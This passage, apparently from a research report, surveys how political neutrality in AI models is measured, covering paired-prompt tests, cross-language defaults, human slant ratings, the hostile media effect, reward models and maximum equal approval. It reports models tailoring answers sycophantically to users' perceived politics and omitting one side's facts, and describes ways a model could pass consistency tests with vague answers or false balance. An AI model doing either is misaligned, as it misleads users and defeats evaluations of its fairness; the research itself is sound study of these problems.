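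The criterion on opposing perspectives is a partial remedy, because it would show that neither piece mentions the other side, but it doesn't affect the main score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, yet it acknowledged opposing views less often than Llama 4, which scored lowest. The ideal rate is also unclear. A student who asks for a persuasive essay for a debate may not want the other side's case in it, and OpenAI's judge makes an exception for such requests.

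A model could also treat opposing requests alike by giving useless answers to both, such as saying only that the issue is complex and people disagree. Anthropic's count of refusals might miss this, since the model did not refuse. The criterion for even-handedness requires helpful answers, but the judge has to enforce that. When Anthropic had GPT-5 judge part of the test, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude failed them. The two judges differed most over Llama 4, so that model's low score partly reflects how strictly the judge treated vague answers and differences in persuasiveness.

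A harder problem arises when one side has better evidence. Suppose a user asks what research shows that humans are warming the planet, and another asks what research shows that natural variation alone is responsible. An honest model would list many strong studies in the first answer and describe the evidence as weak in the second. Anthropic's judge checks whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong, so it might fail the honest pair. A model could pass by exaggerating the weak case or leaving out much of the strong one, which would be false balance.

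A tester could avoid such cases by including only topics on which both sides have a respectable argument. But picking those topics requires the kind of judgement that a consistency test was supposed to make unnecessary. The tester could also require both answers to be equally accurate instead of equally strong, but the judge would then need to know the evidence on every topic.

### What the model writes when nobody asks for a side

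A model might write equally good newsletters for supporters and opponents of the crisis team, but produce the slanted summary B when a user simply asks what the council did. Comparing the newsletters would not reveal that slant, so the tester also has to look at what the model writes by default.

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) examined these defaults across 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten on the topic without taking a side. Many of the prompts were for news articles, editorials or reports. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the "for" passages from the "against" ones, then used it to place each neutral passage on a scale between them. They call the average position of the neutral passages the neutral point.

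Like the Polarization Index of Vijay and colleagues, this method compares a model's default with its own partisan writing. It therefore can't show whether the neutral point is fair, but it can show whether that point moves when something irrelevant changes.

The passages varied a great deal. Most of the variation (88%) was between passages by the same model, on the same topic and in the same language, whose prompts differed only in wording and emphasis. Of the remaining, systematic variation, 62% was related to the language of the prompt, 26% to the topic and 12% to the model.

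No language leaned consistently one way across all topics. The effect of language was largest for democracy and gender, and smallest for renewable energy. The pattern was similar across models from different companies. The average of any ten models predicted the results of the eleventh fairly well, with a mean correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The prompts were translations of the same short phrases, so some of the apparent effect of language could come from the translator's choices. To estimate how much such choices matter, Amayuelas and colleagues compared prompts that used interchangeable expressions, such as "about" and "regarding".

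| What changed | Typical movement of the neutral point |
|---|---|
| The language | 0.284 |
| One expression for another with the same meaning | 0.163 |
| The model | 0.085 |

Language mattered more than the choice of synonym, which suggests that translation alone does not explain the result. But replacing "about" with "regarding" moved the neutral point nearly twice as far as switching to another company's model. If a test words each question only one way, researchers could easily mistake an effect of wording for a political difference between models.

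The classifier is unreliable for single passages. Its scores correlated at only 0.31 to 0.37 with those of three human raters, whose scores correlated at 0.64 with each other. It agreed with them much better on topic averages, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single score.

These results weaken any claim to neutrality that rests on tests in English. OpenAI says its early results indicate that its five categories of bias also apply in other regions. Even if they do, a model could favour one side in English and the other in Thai.

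Amayuelas and colleagues also had an AI judge compare matching "for" and "against" passages, following Anthropic's procedure. The judge marked 14.5% of the 12,318 pairs as failures, although other judges were more lenient. The failures were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change. All 11 models usually gave more help to the "for" side and hedged more in the "against" passages.

Some of the requests reflected views that hardly anyone holds. The "against" prompts on healthcare asked models to oppose "medical services", and those on education asked them to oppose "school systems". A weaker case against these need not be a sign of political slant. This explanation works less well for gender policies and immigration, which many people do oppose. The judge also passed a pair if the model declined both requests, so this version of the test did not penalise equally unhelpful answers.

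### When the model knows who is asking

Equal treatment can also mean that everyone gets the same answer to the same question. Language models often give different answers because of sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Users can reveal their politics by stating an opinion or by describing themselves, and *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately.

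GPT-4.1 wrote 450 political dilemmas and a short factual news item for each. One item reported that stricter air quality standards had led to 22% more investment in renewable energy projects and 12% higher compliance costs for manufacturers. Thirteen models commented on these items under four conditions: given no information about the user, given the user's political group (one of nine), given the user's opinion, or given both the group and the opinion. Three AI judges rated each comment from −10 (strongly left-leaning) to +10 (strongly right-leaning).

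All 13 models moved towards the politics they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the most sensitive. The gap between its shift to the right for right-leaning groups and its shift to the left for left-leaning ones was 15.8 points. When given only an opinion, however, it moved slightly in the opposite direction.

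Meta's Llama 3.3 showed the reverse pattern, with a gap of 4.6 points for group labels and 10.3 for opinions. Across the 13 models, those that reacted most to labels tended to react least to opinions. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have made Kimi look resistant to sycophancy.

When the two kinds of information conflicted, the stereotype of a user's group could outweigh what the user had written. Kimi still moved 6.9 points to the right when a user from a group called Committed Conservatives expressed a left-leaning opinion.

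The judges also recorded how the comments became slanted:

| What the model knew about the user | Comments that treated one position as the only defensible one | Comments that left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political group | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

The last column matters most for news summaries. Omissions became more than four times as common when the model had both pieces of information. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have both without the user mentioning politics again.

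The experiment probably overstates how much models would adapt an ordinary summary to the user, because its instructions told them to give an opinion and to write for a user with the background provided. But Fu and colleagues tested only single answers, and a model might shift further towards a user's views over a long conversation. The AI judges' ratings also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63 on a sample of 100 comments).

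A sycophantic model can treat opposing groups alike. If it moves five points left for every progressive and five points right for every conservative, its average slant is zero, but every user gets a slanted answer. Fisher and colleagues would call this reflective neutrality. A model that gave everyone summary B would show no sycophancy, but all its users would miss the opponents' facts.

### Mirrored news stories

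A request to summarise the news takes no side, so it has no opposite to compare it with. A tester could instead reverse the story, so that the council moves $4 million from the crisis team to police overtime rather than the other way round. The tester would keep the trial results, the fatal shooting and the police response times the same, and reword the union's warning to fit.

The model summarises both stories, and the tester counts the facts that help each side. If the model includes the trial and the shooting both times but leaves out the response times and the union's warning, it favours the crisis team. If it includes the trial and the shooting when summarising the first story, but the response times and the union's warning when summarising the second, it favours whatever the council decided. With only the original story, the tester could not tell these two faults apart, because the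 model would write summary B in either case.

The invented story would have to be as believable as the real one. If a model was trained on hundreds of articles about cities that fund crisis teams and few about cities that close them, it may handle the mirrored version differently because that version is unfamiliar. As with the count for a single story, the tester would also need to know the total number of facts.

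## Can people judge whether a text is neutral?

A tester who counts the facts in a summary has to decide which facts matter and whom they help. The tester can leave that judgement to readers by asking them which side the text favours. Their answer, the text's perceived slant, directly measures whether people see a model as fair, but it is only a proxy for whether the model is fair.

### What Americans saw in AI answers

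In a survey published in May 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked 10,007 Americans to judge answers to 30 political questions from 24 AI models made by eight companies. The questions covered topics such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty, on which people can agree about the facts and still disagree about what matters.

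Respondents compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. They made 180,126 assessments, about 18 per respondent and 250 for every combination of model and question.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that for 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the answers from all eight companies' models and Democrats saw one in the answers from seven, but Republicans thought the slant was larger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and the models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second largest. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

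On the death penalty, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the US should abolish it because abolition "promotes fairness", and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Respondents placed this answer on the left. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states disagree, and respondents saw its answer as neutral. But American raters' idea of the centre is specific to their country. In Germany, whose constitution has banned the death penalty since 1949, few readers would see support for abolition as a sign of party loyalty.

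When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to take a neutral stance, people saw less slant, especially Republicans, and rated the answers as better. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later round covering models released up to late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted.

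The answers written under the neutral instruction contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", so some of the improvement may have come from tone. Suppose a chatbot added "This is a complex issue that deserves careful consideration" to summary B of the council vote, which leaves out the opponents' facts. Readers might well think the summary was fairer, but they still wouldn't learn that police response times had risen.

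Hall warned that people may see a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. He told Harrison that a model that simply states the facts might seem biased because of its tone, and that the team planned to test questions with clear factual answers. The three researchers doubt that this explains their own results, since their questions were mostly about values and members of both parties saw a slant. The Democrats' agreement is the stronger reason, because partisans usually err by seeing slant against their own side.

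### Why both sides see bias against them

Partisans tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, a tendency called the hostile media effect. Vallone, Ross and Lepper gave the classic demonstration in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). They showed 144 Stanford students the same six US network news segments, 36 minutes in total, about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Lebanese militiamen had carried out the killings, and much of the coverage concerned how far Israel was responsible. The students then filled in a questionnaire.

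| Question | Pro-Israeli students (68) | Mixed or neutral (49) | Pro-Arab students (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel, from 1 (biased against) to 9 (biased in favour), with 5 as fair | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

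This result seems to have two causes, which the council story can illustrate. Summary A gives two facts for each side. A supporter of the crisis team might accept that description and still call the summary biased, because they think the evidence is mostly on the team's side and equal space makes a weak case look strong. Another supporter might remember the union's warning and the slow response times much better than the successful trial, and so believe that A contained more against the team than for it. Vallone and colleagues found signs of both. The two groups gave very different accounts of what the programmes contained, and they still disagreed about fairness after a statistical adjustment for those accounts.

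In both partisan groups, students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their own side. This may be because they could think of more facts that the programmes left out.

The experiment shows that the two partisan groups could not both be right about the coverage, but it does not show that the coverage was neutral. Vallone and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent measure of its fairness. The neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group, which might suggest that the programmes were hard on Israel. But the neutral students who knew more about the conflict gave ratings about midway between those of the two sides.

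The effect also depends on people caring about the subject. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. Among those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers tried to reproduce this result with specific articles but found no general tendency, apparently because few participants still had strong feelings about either candidate.

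Later experiments have mostly found the same effect. *The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, combined 46 results from 23 studies in which opposing partisans rated the same text or broadcast. The average gap between the two sides was 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that the average left-wing reader places a text further to the right than about 75% of right-wing readers do. Four statistical checks gave no sign that researchers had left unwelcome results unpublished.

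An earlier analysis of 34 studies by Hansen and Kim (2011) found a correlation of 0.296. Krismer criticised its statistics and its mixing of experiments with general opinion surveys, but that correlation converts to a gap of roughly 0.62 standard deviations, which is almost the same result.

Krismer's analysis included texts that really were slanted. Both sides may agree on the direction of such a text's slant, but the side it disfavours sees more of it. Communication researchers call this the relative hostile media effect. The AI survey closely matches this pattern, since Democrats and Republicans both saw a left slant and Republicans saw a larger one. If partisanship alone explained the results, Democrats should have seen the answers as leaning right.

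### What the effect does to an average

Suppose 100 people rate a perfectly neutral summary on a scale where 0 is neutral, positive numbers mean it favours the right and negative numbers mean it favours the left. The pool contains 65 people on the left, who each see the summary as one point to the right, and 35 on the right, who each see it as one point to the left. The average is

(65 × 1 + 35 × −1) / 100 = 0.30

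so the neutral summary appears to favour the right. A developer who rewards the model for an average of zero will push it to the left. If ratings move in step with the text, training will settle on a summary that is 0.30 points left of neutral. People on the left will then rate it +0.70 and people on the right −1.30, and the average will be exactly zero. The developer's figures will show a neutral model, while the smaller group, which already thought the summary biased, has been given a real reason to complain.

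One fix is to average the ratings within each side and then average the two results, as AllSides does in its blind surveys. Here that gives (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, whatever the mix of raters. But this works only if both sides misjudge the text by the same amount. If the left sees the neutral summary as 0.5 to the right and the right sees it as 1.5 to the left, the average becomes −0.5 and training moves the model to the right, so the side that sees more bias benefits. That side's ratings may not even be sincere, since Vallone and colleagues noted that partisans sometimes complain of bias in the hope of better treatment.

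Their own data show how much depends on the choice of average. On their scale, where 5 is fair, the same news programmes come out as follows:

| Whose ratings count | Average |
|---|---|
| The neutral students only | 3.8 |
| All 144 students equally | 3.9 |
| The two partisan sides, with equal weight for each | 4.8 |

An editor who relied on either of the first two averages would make the coverage friendlier to Israel, while one who relied on the third would hardly change it. The ratings provide no way to determine which editor is right.

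The difficulty is that each rating is a sum:

rating = slant of the text + shift of the rater

Averaging over more raters doesn't remove the average of their shifts. Ten thousand people drawn from the same lopsided pool would still give 0.30, with less sampling error.

Subtracting one rating from another works better, because if the same people rate two texts and their own views shift both ratings by the same amount, the difference between the ratings is the difference between the texts. Comparing answers head to head can therefore show that Alibaba's answer on the death penalty is to the left of Google's, even if every rater is partisan. It can't show where the neutral point is, so a developer would know which way a change had moved the model but not when to stop. The shift may also vary between texts, because people react more strongly to some topics and phrases than to others, and then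 subtraction removes only part of it.

### The same words can get different ratings

Raters also respond to where they think a text comes from. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022), in *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, had 817 Americans read a short, neutral report about a police officer. Some saw it attributed to CNN and others to Fox News. When the officer had killed a civilian, conservatives saw more bias in the CNN version than in the identical Fox version. The effect of the label differed by about 0.9 points, on a scale from 0 to 4, between the most liberal and the most conservative readers. When the officer had saved someone's life, the label made no clear difference to how conservatives and liberals rated the report.

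Labelling a text as AI-written can also affect how fair it seems. Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski, in *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025), ran two experiments with 1,197 Americans. Everyone read the same article on gun regulation, with balanced arguments for and against. People who thought an AI had written it saw less hostility towards their own side than people who thought a journalist had. The researchers expected the benefit to be greatest among people who already liked AI, but it disappeared in that group. A chatbot's summary could therefore seem fairer than a newspaper's because of its label, at least to readers who weren't already enthusiastic about AI.

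The way people are asked about bias can affect how much they see. In *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, Litovsky (2021) asked 102 people about a *New York Times* report of a knife attack on Israelis. Participants answered eight specific questions with the article in front of them, such as those about loaded words, missing information and the headline. They also gave overall judgements without being able to look back at it. They saw less bias when they answered the specific questions. Those who gave their overall judgement first then found more bias in the details, perhaps because they were looking for evidence to support that judgement.

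Litovsky changed both the type of question and access to the text, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Litovsky was also the only judge of whether the article was neutral to begin with. Still, it is easy to follow the practical advice to let raters keep the text and to ask them about particulars before asking for a verdict.

A human rating depends on the text, the rater, the label on the text, and the wording of the question. A developer can hide the label and keep the wording constant, but the rater's politics are harder to remove. If the developer wants to know whether the public trusts a chatbot, those politics are part of what the rating should measure.

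### Journalists as raters

Professional raters might do better, since they have practice in separating their views from their work. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used such raters for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news.

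The journalists checked each answer for accuracy, sourcing and context. They also checked two things that come closer to neutrality, which were whether the answer separated opinion from fact and whether it editorialised, meaning that it added a judgement of its own. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. But the most common kind was poor sourcing, which affected 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems. An answer could fail by linking to the wrong page, so the 45% does not measure slant.

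The criterion on editorialising is more useful than the headline figure because it is narrow and raters can compare the answer with its source. In an earlier assessment by the BBC alone, Perplexity cited the BBC for an account of the Middle East in which Iran showed "restraint" and Israel was "aggressive", but the BBC's report had used neither word. Two journalists with opposite views of Israel could both confirm this by reading the report, though they might never agree on whether the answer was fair overall.

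That comparison uses the source as the standard, so summary B would pass if the chatbot had read only the left-leaning report. The journalist might catch the omission under the criterion on context, but only if they know about the response times and think they matter. Broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because chatbots use their reporting to compete with them for an audience.

Expertise doesn't remove a rater's politics either. The best-informed partisans in the Beirut experiment saw the most bias against their side, and a foreign correspondent may also have strong views about a subject they know well. AllSides's politically mixed panels are one way to deal with this. The EBU's journalists and Westwood's respondents rated different answers and looked for different faults, so comparing their ratings doesn't show how much training helps. To find that out, researchers would need journalists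 and ordinary readers to rate the same answers on the same questions.

### From ratings to reward models

A developer who trains a reward model on human ratings would expect it to pick up the raters' politics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay et al., 2024) tested this with more than 13,000 pairs of political statements. In one pair, the left-leaning statement called for heavy government subsidies for health care, and the right-leaning one held that private markets were the best way to keep it affordable. A reward model leans left if it usually gives the left-leaning statement the higher score, and several publicly available models trained on human preferences did so.

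The raters' politics could explain that lean. But Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models only on factual data, teaching them to score true statements above false ones. These models also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further. The lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

The lean doesn't show that left-wing opinions are truer, because most of the statements in the pairs were about what governments ought to do, which factual training data can't settle. A reward model also starts as a language model and keeps the associations it learned from its original training text. Training on facts may have taught it to prefer sentences that sound like science writing, and left-leaning statements about climate may sound more like that. Because no rater's political preferences entered the factual training, a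 biased pool of raters can't be the only source of the lean.

These models were small by today's standards, and the experiment is two years old. Later studies compared models before and after the second stage of training, in which developers use rewards, and found that this stage generally increases a liberal lean. Biased raters and inherited associations would explain that result equally well. Finished products still had the lean in 2026, when Stray and colleagues found that the default answers of every model they tested except Grok won more approval from the liberal side. Less than a year earlier, Hall's respondents had placed Grok furthest to the left.

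## Is a neutral answer one that both sides approve of?

An average of people's ratings can't show whether both sides are content or their complaints cancel out. Stray's maximum equal approval instead keeps the two sides' ratings separate, and its target is the highest approval that both sides share. Stray and colleagues have since expressed the idea as a formula and tested it on 7,434 Americans.

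They justify the idea by arguing, from research into conflict mediation, that the purpose of a neutral source is to keep the trust of people who disagree with each other. If so, it makes sense to ask those people whether they approve of an answer.

### The best answer that both sides like equally

Suppose an issue has two sides, and a chatbot could give many different answers to a question about it. For each answer, let s₁ and s₂ be the approval scores from the first and second sides, where each score is the average rating from people on that side, from 0 to 1. In the study, people said how far they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". "Strongly disagree" counted as 0, "Disagree" as 0.25, and so on up to 1.

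The calculation has two steps. First, discard every answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other one scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other side. The answers that survive form the Pareto frontier. Then choose the answer on the frontier whose two scores are closest together:

y* = the answer y on the frontier with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The study's average scores show why both steps are needed:

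| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Gap | Beaten by another answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | No |
| GPT, arguing the liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | No |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | No |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | No |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | Yes, by GPT's balanced answer |

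Grok's default answers are as even as the balanced ones, but both sides like them less. A developer who looked only at the gap would call the two equally neutral. The first step removes Grok's answers, and the second then picks the balanced ones. (These figures are averages over all 20 issues in the study. Stray and colleagues work out the frontier separately for each issue.)

The rule also handles summaries that get equal scores from both sides because they say little. Suppose summary A includes two facts for each side, and supporters of the council's crisis team score it 0.66 while opponents score it 0.64. Summary D reports only the vote, and both groups score it 0.50. D has no gap between its scores, but the rule chooses A because both groups score it higher.

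### When do the two scores meet?

Under certain assumptions, the frontier contains exactly one point where s₁ = s₂. It can't contain two, because if one answer scored 0.6 with both sides and another scored 0.7 with both, the first would not be on the frontier. To show there is at least one, Stray and colleagues assume that the frontier is continuous, which is plausible because a writer can reword an answer in countless small ways, each of which might shift approval slightly. If the first side's score is higher at one end of the frontier and the second side's is higher at the other, the scores must be equal somewhere in between.

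Stray and colleagues state this last condition a little too loosely. They require only that some answer pleases the first side more and some answer pleases the second side more, but both answers must also be on the frontier. For example, a garbled answer with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 pleases the first side more, but every answer on the frontier might still please the second side more, with scores ranging from (0.5, 0.9) to (0.6, 0.7). No answer on the frontier would then please both sides equally, and the formula would select (0.6, 0.7). This problem doesn't arise with the averages above because the conservative and liberal cases are at opposite ends of the frontier.

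A tester has only a handful of answers, so the two sides' scores will rarely match exactly, and the result can depend on how the tester defines "closest". For example, if two unbeaten answers have scores of (0.70, 0.60) and (0.61, 0.80), the first has the smaller gap, but the second has the higher minimum, 0.61 against 0.60. Stray and colleagues tried the difference, the ratio and the minimum, and all three rules chose the balanced answer on 60% of issues.

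The result also depends on which answers the tester tried. If someone later writes a better answer, the current best may no longer be on the frontier. The test can therefore show that an answer is the most neutral of those tested, but it can't rule out a better one.

### What Americans approved of

The study covered 20 issues on which Americans are divided over values, such as abortion, school vouchers and carbon taxes. For each issue, the researchers took ten questions from Reddit posts and lightly edited them. Two were neutral, four were charged in favour of a policy and four against it. Only the neutral question about school vouchers had to be written from scratch.

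Five models (GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) answered all 200 questions in their default manner. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for each side. To make a balanced answer, it then shortened these two into equal paragraphs and added an opening and a closing that took no side. Each side came first in half of the balanced answers. This gave eight answers to each question, or 1,600 in total, each limited to about 150 words.

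Each of the 7,434 participants read four answers, each on a different issue, without knowing which model had written them. They rated every answer on seven statements, giving 208,152 ratings in total. Participants also gave their own position on each issue, which determined the side they were counted on. Party labels would have been a poor substitute, because most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the general left–right divide.

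The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and achieved maximum equal approval on 12. The default answers of GPT and Gemini each achieved it on three issues, and Claude's did on two. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech, the best scored about 0.70 with both.

People approved of a balanced answer only slightly less than one that took their side. Average approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals, a drop of under 10% for each. This matters commercially because a company might hesitate to sell a neutral chatbot if its customers preferred a flattering one. But approval fell much more on some issues. With the balanced answer, conservatives' approval was 26% lower on abortion, and liberals' approval was 14% lower on moving money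 from the police to social services.

The results for single issues are less certain than the averages. The study collected 29,736 readings of answers, or about 19 for each answer and 186 for each kind of answer on each issue. If the two sides were equal in size, about 93 of those 186 came from each side. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 0.3, the standard error of each side's score is about 0.03, so chance could determine which kind of answer wins when the scores are close. The winner on an issue is also a kind of answer, averaged over ten questions. Nobody has yet used the method to find the best wording of a particular text.

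The study also did not test news summaries. The balanced answers are more like summary C, which gives one sentence to each side's arguments, than summary A, which reports facts. Readers can tell whether a paragraph argues their case well, but they may not notice when a summary leaves out a fact.

### Do people distinguish fairness from approval?

Stray originally proposed asking people whether an answer fairly represented their view alongside others, which he stressed was different from asking whether it was the text they wanted. The published study nevertheless used plain approval for its main results. It also asked participants whether the answer was fair, was biased against their view, included their view and summarised the issue well.

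The ratings were correlated, and all five statements produced similar frontiers. Studies of news credibility have found the same pattern: people rate a report's accuracy, fairness and completeness as if all three ratings reflected a single opinion. Stray and colleagues conclude that they measured something stable, which they call "ideologically-motivated approval of AI responses".

The results barely depend on the choice of question, which is reassuring, but this may be because people first decide whether they like a text and then call it fair or biased accordingly. If so, asking about fairness adds nothing to asking about approval. The survey's layout may have encouraged this, because participants rated the same text on all five statements on one screen. To separate fairness from approval, researchers would need unfair texts that one side would like, such as a summary that leaves out the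 other side's best fact, and would have to check whether readers on the favoured side give them lower fairness ratings.

The study contains some evidence that people consider a one-sided answer in their favour about as fair as a balanced one. When an answer changed from taking a participant's side to presenting both sides, agreement that it was fair fell by 2% at most. A fairness rating from one side is therefore almost useless for detecting slant towards that side. Maximum equal approval works only because people on the other side notice the slant.

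Participants' trust in the AI and their willingness to use it again also rose with approval. Stray and colleagues consider this a success because they think the purpose of neutrality is to be trusted by everyone. For a government agency that wants its chatbot to leave nothing important out, broad trust is useful but is not the same as completeness.

### Can both sides approve of something false?

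Stray and colleagues accept that approval is not the same as truth, but they hypothesise that an answer both sides approve of should be reasonably accurate, because each side will object to answers that mislead in the other's favour. For example, if an answer misleads readers in favour of a carbon tax, opponents of the tax will rate it lower. Stray and colleagues leave this hypothesis for later work.

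The argument depends on somebody noticing errors and omissions. If a summary of the council story said that the crisis team had needed police help on 400 calls instead of 40, the team's supporters would probably complain. But neither side would have a reason to complain if the summary gave the wrong date for the vote, and neither would object to a mistake that both believed or to the omission of a fact that neither had heard. The participants had little opportunity to check anything, because the whole survey took about ten minutes.

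Their comments also suggest that people credit an answer with accuracy when they agree with it. A language model sorted the comments by the reasons people gave. Of the people who liked an answer that argued for one side, 26% mentioned factual accuracy, compared with 13% of those who liked a balanced answer, even though GPT 5.4 had made the balanced answers by shortening the one-sided ones.

Restricting the issues to questions of value avoids part of the problem, but users also asked other kinds of questions about those issues. In one of the Reddit questions on deportation, someone asked whether immigration officers could arrest a neighbour who had slammed a door while speaking Spanish. This is a legal question, and an answer with a paragraph for each side doesn't suit it.

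In *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) planned to include factual questions with well-established answers and to measure people's opinions before and after they read an answer, to see whether any change came from better arguments. The published study did neither, so nobody yet knows whether the method favors accurate answers when one side is wrong about the facts.

### Does equal treatment favour the powerful?

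The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon criticizes formal equality because equal treatment can preserve an unequal situation. Her criticism applies to a rule that gives a dominant group and the people it oppresses the same say over what counts as neutral.

Stray and colleagues give three replies. First, less powerful groups are often minorities, and requiring approval from both sides gives a minority more weight than its numbers would. Second, openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side to a different source, which would defeat the purpose. Third, the two sides usually disagree about which of them is weaker.

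The first reply's protection for minorities can also benefit the more powerful side. In a dispute over raising taxes on the wealthy, the smaller side might well be the richer one. If 90% of people supported the tax and 10% opposed it, each opponent's rating would count nine times as much as each supporter's. Stray and colleagues allow that a user of their method could instead aim for approval in proportion to each side's size, but that would remove the protection for minorities. The third reply is stronger, because a developer who wanted to correct for power would have to decide which side has more of it, and that is often part of what the two sides disagree about.

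Requiring equal approval favors whichever side is harder to please, as averaging the two sides' ratings does. Suppose conservatives distrusted AI and rated every answer 0.10 lower. The balanced answer would then score 0.58 with them and 0.69 with liberals, so it would no longer count as neutral. To equalize the scores, the developer would have to move the answer towards the conservative case. If approval changes steadily between the balanced answer and the conservative case, the scores would meet at 0.60, about 40% of the way to the conservative case. The shift is large because taking a side gains little approval from that side and loses a lot from the other.

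This did not happen in the study, where the average gap for the balanced answer was only 0.01. But it could happen in a country where one party campaigns against AI companies.

### Who decides what the sides are?

For each issue, the researchers searched past opinion polls for the question that best captured the main disagreement. For gun control, they chose one of three candidates, which contrasted stricter controls with the right to own guns, partly because pollsters had asked it in 39 surveys over three decades. The choice is sensible, but it depends on the assumption that two sides are enough to represent the disagreement.

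Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides automatically, with a program that would group people by how similar their opinions are and pick a fixed number of positions to represent them. If there are *n* people and *k* positions, any group of at least *n*/*k* people with sufficiently similar views is guaranteed representation. With four positions, a group needs a quarter of the population, so a group with 20% has no guarantee unless somebody raises *k* to five. Whoever chooses *k* therefore still decides how large a group must be to be guaranteed representation.

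### Readers who reject the other side

Some readers will not approve of any answer that includes their opponents' views. After reading a balanced answer on school vouchers, one participant wrote that "there are not two sides of this coin" and that supporters of vouchers were wrong. Stray and colleagues think this attitude explains the large losses on abortion and police funding, because their balanced answers always gave each side a paragraph.

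The explanation is plausible for abortion, where many opponents think the other side is defending murder, but equal paragraphs don't prove it, because one could still contain a weaker argument. Participants strongly disliked about 4% of the balanced answers (roughly 150 cases). In their comments, they complained of false balance in 10% of those cases and said the answer was one-sided in 45%. Many of those who called an answer one-sided apparently accepted that both sides deserved space but thought their own had been treated unfairly, as the hostile media effect would predict.

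The definition still applies when there are such readers, since it requires only the highest equal approval that anyone can reach. Stray imagined that only 20% of each side might approve of the best answer to whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. He would still prefer that answer to one approved of by 80% of one side and nobody on the other. But an answer with 20% approval doesn't achieve the purpose that justified the definition, because most people on both sides would have no reason to trust it. A developer should therefore report the level of approval as well as the gap between the sides.

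### Counting the viewpoints an answer covers

A different approach drops the requirement of equal approval and counts how many viewpoints an answer represents. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) named this goal Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider reasonable in public debate. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned it into a measure called OvertonScore:

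coverage = viewpoints represented in the answer / all viewpoints in the window

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over many questions. To find the viewpoints, the researchers asked 1,208 Americans to write their opinions and vote on one another's. A program then grouped people who had voted alike. Everyone also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each model's answer represented their perspective. A viewpoint counted as covered if its group's average rating was at least 4.

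The program found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version, which counts each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it, would give the same answer 0.66. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws would still get a weighted score of 0.61, so the weighted version can reward an answer that argues for the majority and ignores everyone else.

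Eight models from 2024 and 2025 averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted version. Even combining the best answers from all eight would have reached only 0.69. The small groups may partly explain these figures. Each question had about 60 participants, so the average for a viewpoint held by 5% of them came from only three people's ratings. The cut-off is also abrupt, because a group averaging 3.9 counts the same as one that feels completely ignored.

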